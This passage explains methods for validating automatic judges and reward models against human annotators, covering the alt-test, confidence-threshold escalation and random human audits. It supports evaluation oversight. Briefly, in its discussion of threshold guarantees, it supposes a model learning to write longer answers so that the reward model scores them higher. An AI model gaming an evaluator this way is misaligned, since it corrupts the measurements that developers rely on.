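| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
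| Comparison of two conversations (MT-bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval. No model passed with any prompting method on MT-bench, the only task that involved choosing between two language models' responses. However, GPT-4o did at least as well as the expert left out on 77% of MT-bench items, the same share as on the emotional-support task, where it passed. Each expert had judged only about 82 items on MT-bench, compared with 640 on the emotional-support task, so a lack of data may partly explain the failure.

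A pass can also mislead when most of the human answers are the same. Experts gave 89% of SummEval's summaries the top mark for consistency. Mistral, a small model that also gave mostly top marks, passed the test for consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset had only a 0.12 correlation with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare answers in such cases. The same problem could arise with preferences if one language model wins almost every comparison, because a reward model that always chose that model's response would match most human votes.

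### What a pass would mean for a reward model

The alt-test uses only an evaluator's answers, so it would also work for a reward model, although Calderon and colleagues did not test one. When people compare two responses, the reward model's answer is the response with the higher reward. Rewards have no fixed scale, so if people gave ratings instead, the developer could convert both the ratings and the rewards to ranks. If people could declare ties, the developer would have to decide how small a gap in reward counts as a tie.

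A reward model can pass the alt-test and still give the wrong win rate. In the running example, it agrees with people on about 74% of prompts. If people agree with each other 72.6% of the time, as Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did, the reward model matches the other annotators slightly better than the person left out does. With a few hundred pairs, it would almost certainly pass. Its win rate for model A would still be 64.75% instead of 55%, because the alt-test counts errors the same way whichever model they favour. The developer can detect this bias with the same labels by comparing how often people and the reward model choose A.

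The alt-test also counts the annotators' shared mistakes as correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the task is to choose among fixed answers, an evaluator gets the best possible result by always giving the majority's answer. If most annotators accept a confident but false response, an evaluator that rejects it does worse on the test.

### When annotators judge different items

The alt-test works poorly when each person judges only a few items, as often happens with preference data. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators rate ten pairs each, which was too few to test the evaluator against each person. It instead reported how often the evaluator did at least as well as the person left out.

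Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, offer a version that does not need to know who gave each judgement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human judgements for each, and replaces one of the three with the evaluator's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, before and after the replacement. The evaluator passes if

alpha with the evaluator + 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people) > alpha among people

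in at least 95% of the resamples. It may therefore increase disagreement by up to 10%.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, 35% passed with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 47% passed with the best prompt for each combination. One dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test's results. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

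On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between language models' responses, agreement among people (alpha) was 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while replacing one with Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12, below the formula's minimum of 0.21.

Passing the test means less when human agreement is low. In simulations, evaluators that answered at random began to pass when agreement among people (alpha) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Alpha was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

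A model can also pass for annotators as a whole but fail for some groups of them. On a dataset about conversational safety, four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### Measuring an evaluator's reliability with fewer labels

A developer may instead want to measure the evaluator's reliability, such as by the correlation between its scores and human ratings. The *Metric Match* method chooses which items people should label for this purpose, whereas active sampling chooses items for estimating an average score.

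The method needs several other automatic evaluators to score every item as well. The developer calculates how closely the evaluator under test agrees with the others over the full set, then draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the labeling budget allows. People label the subset where that agreement is closest to the full-set value. This assumes that a subset typical of the evaluator's agreement with other machines is also typical of its agreement with people.

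The researchers tested five prompted judges on 15 kinds of human rating, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels. On average, *Metric Match* reduced the error in the estimated reliability by 18.7% compared with random selection, and needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. In a medical example, 25 labels selected with *Metric Match* were as good as 50 selected at random. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, using 25 fewer labels saves about $1,040.

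The advantage is unreliable in any one evaluation, since *Metric Match* beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials. With 50 labels, it lost more than half of the trials on two of the four measures of reliability. Its advantage was also smaller when the developer only wanted to know whether reliability was above a threshold such as 0.7.

A developer could use the method for a reward model by measuring rank correlation, which does not depend on the scale of the rewards. But the chosen items are not a simple random sample, so a control variate based on their labels may give a biased win rate.

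### Which training labels should come from people?

People and automatic evaluators can also share a task. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a system called HyPER that decides which preference labels should come from people and which from a language model. It works in two steps:

1. A prediction model estimates how well a reward model would perform if developers trained it on a given combination of human and machine labels. The researchers trained this prediction model on MultiPref, whose 10,000 items have both kinds of label.
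2. A routing strategy looks for the combination with the highest predicted performance, and sends each item to a person or to the language model accordingly.

Reward models trained on HyPER's mixture of human and machine labels scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on either kind alone. Using the reward models to choose the best of several responses on other benchmarks gave a gain of 2% to 3%. HyPER also worked on unseen preference datasets and base models. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

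HyPER is designed to label training data, not to evaluate a finished language model. It chooses the labels that produce a better reward model, so it may leave a machine's mistake uncorrected if fixing it would not improve training. It also sends people an unrepresentative set of prompts. A win rate calculated from its mix of labels could therefore be biased. Its larger gains were also measured on RewardBench, which predicted training results poorly in Frick and colleagues' experiment.

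### Accepting only confident verdicts

For evaluation, a developer can accept an automatic verdict only when the evaluator is confident enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to set the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. If α is the tolerated rate of disagreement, their method guarantees that

P(the judge agrees with people, given that its confidence is above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

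The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk that an unlucky sample of human labels leads to a bad threshold.

To find the threshold, the developer collects human labels for a few hundred pairs. Starting with the strictest threshold, the developer counts how often people disagree with the accepted verdicts and calculates an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate. The developer then lowers the threshold step by step while this limit stays below α. For example, if α and δ are both 0.1 and the judge accepts 200 of the labelled pairs, people can disagree with at most 14 of them (7%), which leaves a margin for chance. When Jung and colleagues left out this margin and used GPT-4 to judge summaries, they met a 90% agreement target in only 48% of trials.

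The method needs a good measure of confidence, because with a poor one the judge must leave more pairs undecided. Jung and colleagues found that prompted judges overestimated how often people would agree with them. So they gave each judge several sets of example human choices, to imitate different annotators, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This cut GPT-4's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) by more than half.

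To save money, each pair went first to the small model Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5 if Mistral was not confident, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 was not confident either. Pairs that none of the three could decide confidently would go to people. The table shows the results for δ = 0.1, so about 90% of trials or more should meet the target.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Pairs decided | Trials that met the target |
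|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (chat responses, with ties) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

Without a threshold, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the Arena pairs and 63% of the Auto-J pairs. Using a threshold raised agreement but left 37% to 57% of pairs undecided.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee requires the labelled pairs to be a random sample of the kind of pairs the judge will decide. Jung and colleagues tested what happens when they are not, by setting the threshold on some Arena models' responses and applying it to other models' responses. With the 85% target, the share of pairs decided fell from 63% to 55%, but the method still met the target in 91% of trials.

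That is reassuring for ordinary differences between models, but nobody had trained these models to raise the judges' scores. Suppose model A learns to write even longer answers, as in the earlier example, and the reward model gives them higher rewards. The gap in reward may then pass the old threshold on prompts where people prefer B, so the reward model would decide more pairs but less accurately.

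The guarantee also applies only to average accuracy across accepted pairs. If one accepted pair in nine concerned safety, a judge could meet a 90% target while being right on 95% of the other pairs and only 50% of the safety pairs.

Some newer methods give a weaker guarantee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) limits the average error rate over all the samples of labels a developer might have drawn, whereas Jung and colleagues' method keeps the error rate within the limit in nine samples out of ten. If the judge accepts 200 labelled pairs and the limit is 10%, *SCOPE* allows 19 errors and Jung and colleagues' method allows 14. The judge can therefore decide more pairs under *SCOPE*, but a developer with an unlucky sample gets more than 10% errors.

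*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) limits the judge's wrong verdicts as a share of all pairs, including those sent to people. If the judge accepts half the pairs, a 10% limit allows up to 20% of the accepted verdicts to be wrong. These methods all cover choices between two responses. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to larger sets of responses.

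### How can a developer tell when a reward model is uncertain?

These experiments all used prompted judges. For a reward model, the simplest measure of confidence is the gap between its rewards for the two responses, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into the probability that one is preferred. Comparing several reward models' scores for a single response is less useful. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that only the differences between rewards matter, so two models can score the same response very differently even if they assign the same gap to every pair of responses.

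One approach is to train a reward model that reads both responses together, then measure how far each pair is from the model's training data. This separates unfamiliar pairs, where a better evaluator can help, from familiar pairs that are hard only because people disagree about them. Sending the unfamiliar pairs to a strong language model prompted to judge them improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

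A small gap between two scores can be a poor signal that the pair needs a second opinion. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested this with a prompted judge. Choosing prompts by the gap gave 5% of the improvement that ideal choices would have given, compared with 26% when the judge stated a range for each score.

The number of pairs that need a second judgment also depends on how good the cheaper evaluator is. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used Claude Opus, a strong prompted judge, as the fallback for cheaper decision models, which write no text. On LLMBar, Opus alone was right 91.7% of the time. When the decision model Jev judged first and sent 10% of items to Opus, accuracy was 90.7%. A weaker decision model had to send 80% of items to Opus to come within one percentage point of Opus's accuracy.

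### Accepted verdicts come from easier pairs

A confidence threshold selects pairs on which people tend to agree. When Jung and colleagues collected several human judgements per pair, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on pairs the judges decided, compared with 82% on the others. An evaluator's accuracy on the pairs it decides therefore overstates its overall accuracy, and a language model's win rate on those pairs may differ from its win rate on all pairs.

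Suppose the reward model in the running example accepts 6,000 of the 10,000 prompts and its verdicts match people's on 85% of them. The table shows one possible breakdown of the results.

| | Accepted (6,000) | Sent to people (4,000) | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 61.7% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Reward model picks A | 71.7% | 54.4% | 64.75% |
| Reward model agrees with people | 85.0% | 56.9% | 73.75% |

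If the developer reports only the accepted verdicts, A's win rate is 71.7%, almost 17 points too high. About seven of those points come from leaving out the harder prompts, where A does worse. The other ten come from the reward model's errors on the prompts it accepted.

Adding the human verdicts on the other 4,000 prompts solves the first problem but only part of the second. The combined win rate is 61%, still six points too high, even though the reward model met an 85% target. The 4,000 human judgements cost $2,000, at $0.50 each. For $310, people could instead judge 620 randomly chosen prompts, which would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of two points. Sending uncertain pairs to people makes sense when every pair needs its own verdict, as in labelling training data, but it is a poor way to estimate a win rate.

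### Checking some accepted verdicts at random

If people judge only the uncertain pairs, they never see the reward model's confident mistakes. In the example, the model wrongly scores A higher on 750 of the accepted prompts and B higher on 150, and judging the other 4,000 more carefully would not reveal these errors.

The remedy is to have people judge a random sample of the accepted pairs too. In 300 checks, they should find about 45 mistakes, 37 or 38 favouring A and seven or eight favouring B. The difference is about 30 in 300, so the reward model overrates A by about ten percentage points on accepted prompts. Subtracting those ten points from A's win rate on accepted prompts removes the bias from the combined win rate, which then has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

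Random checks are less useful for finding rare mistakes. If one accepted verdict in 100 has a particular fault, 300 checks will miss it 5% of the time. If the fault affects one in 1,000, they will miss it 74% of the time. A developer worried about a rare but serious fault should therefore test for it directly.

A second automatic judge can't replace these checks, because judges that share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, may all give the same wrong verdict with high confidence. Human checks, in turn, won't reveal errors that most people miss. Finding those requires experts, reference answers or tests run on the output.

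The checks should continue as the language models change. At the 15% error rate in the example, 300 checks will seldom find more than about 57 mistakes. A higher count suggests that the old threshold no longer works and the developer should set a new one using fresh human labels.
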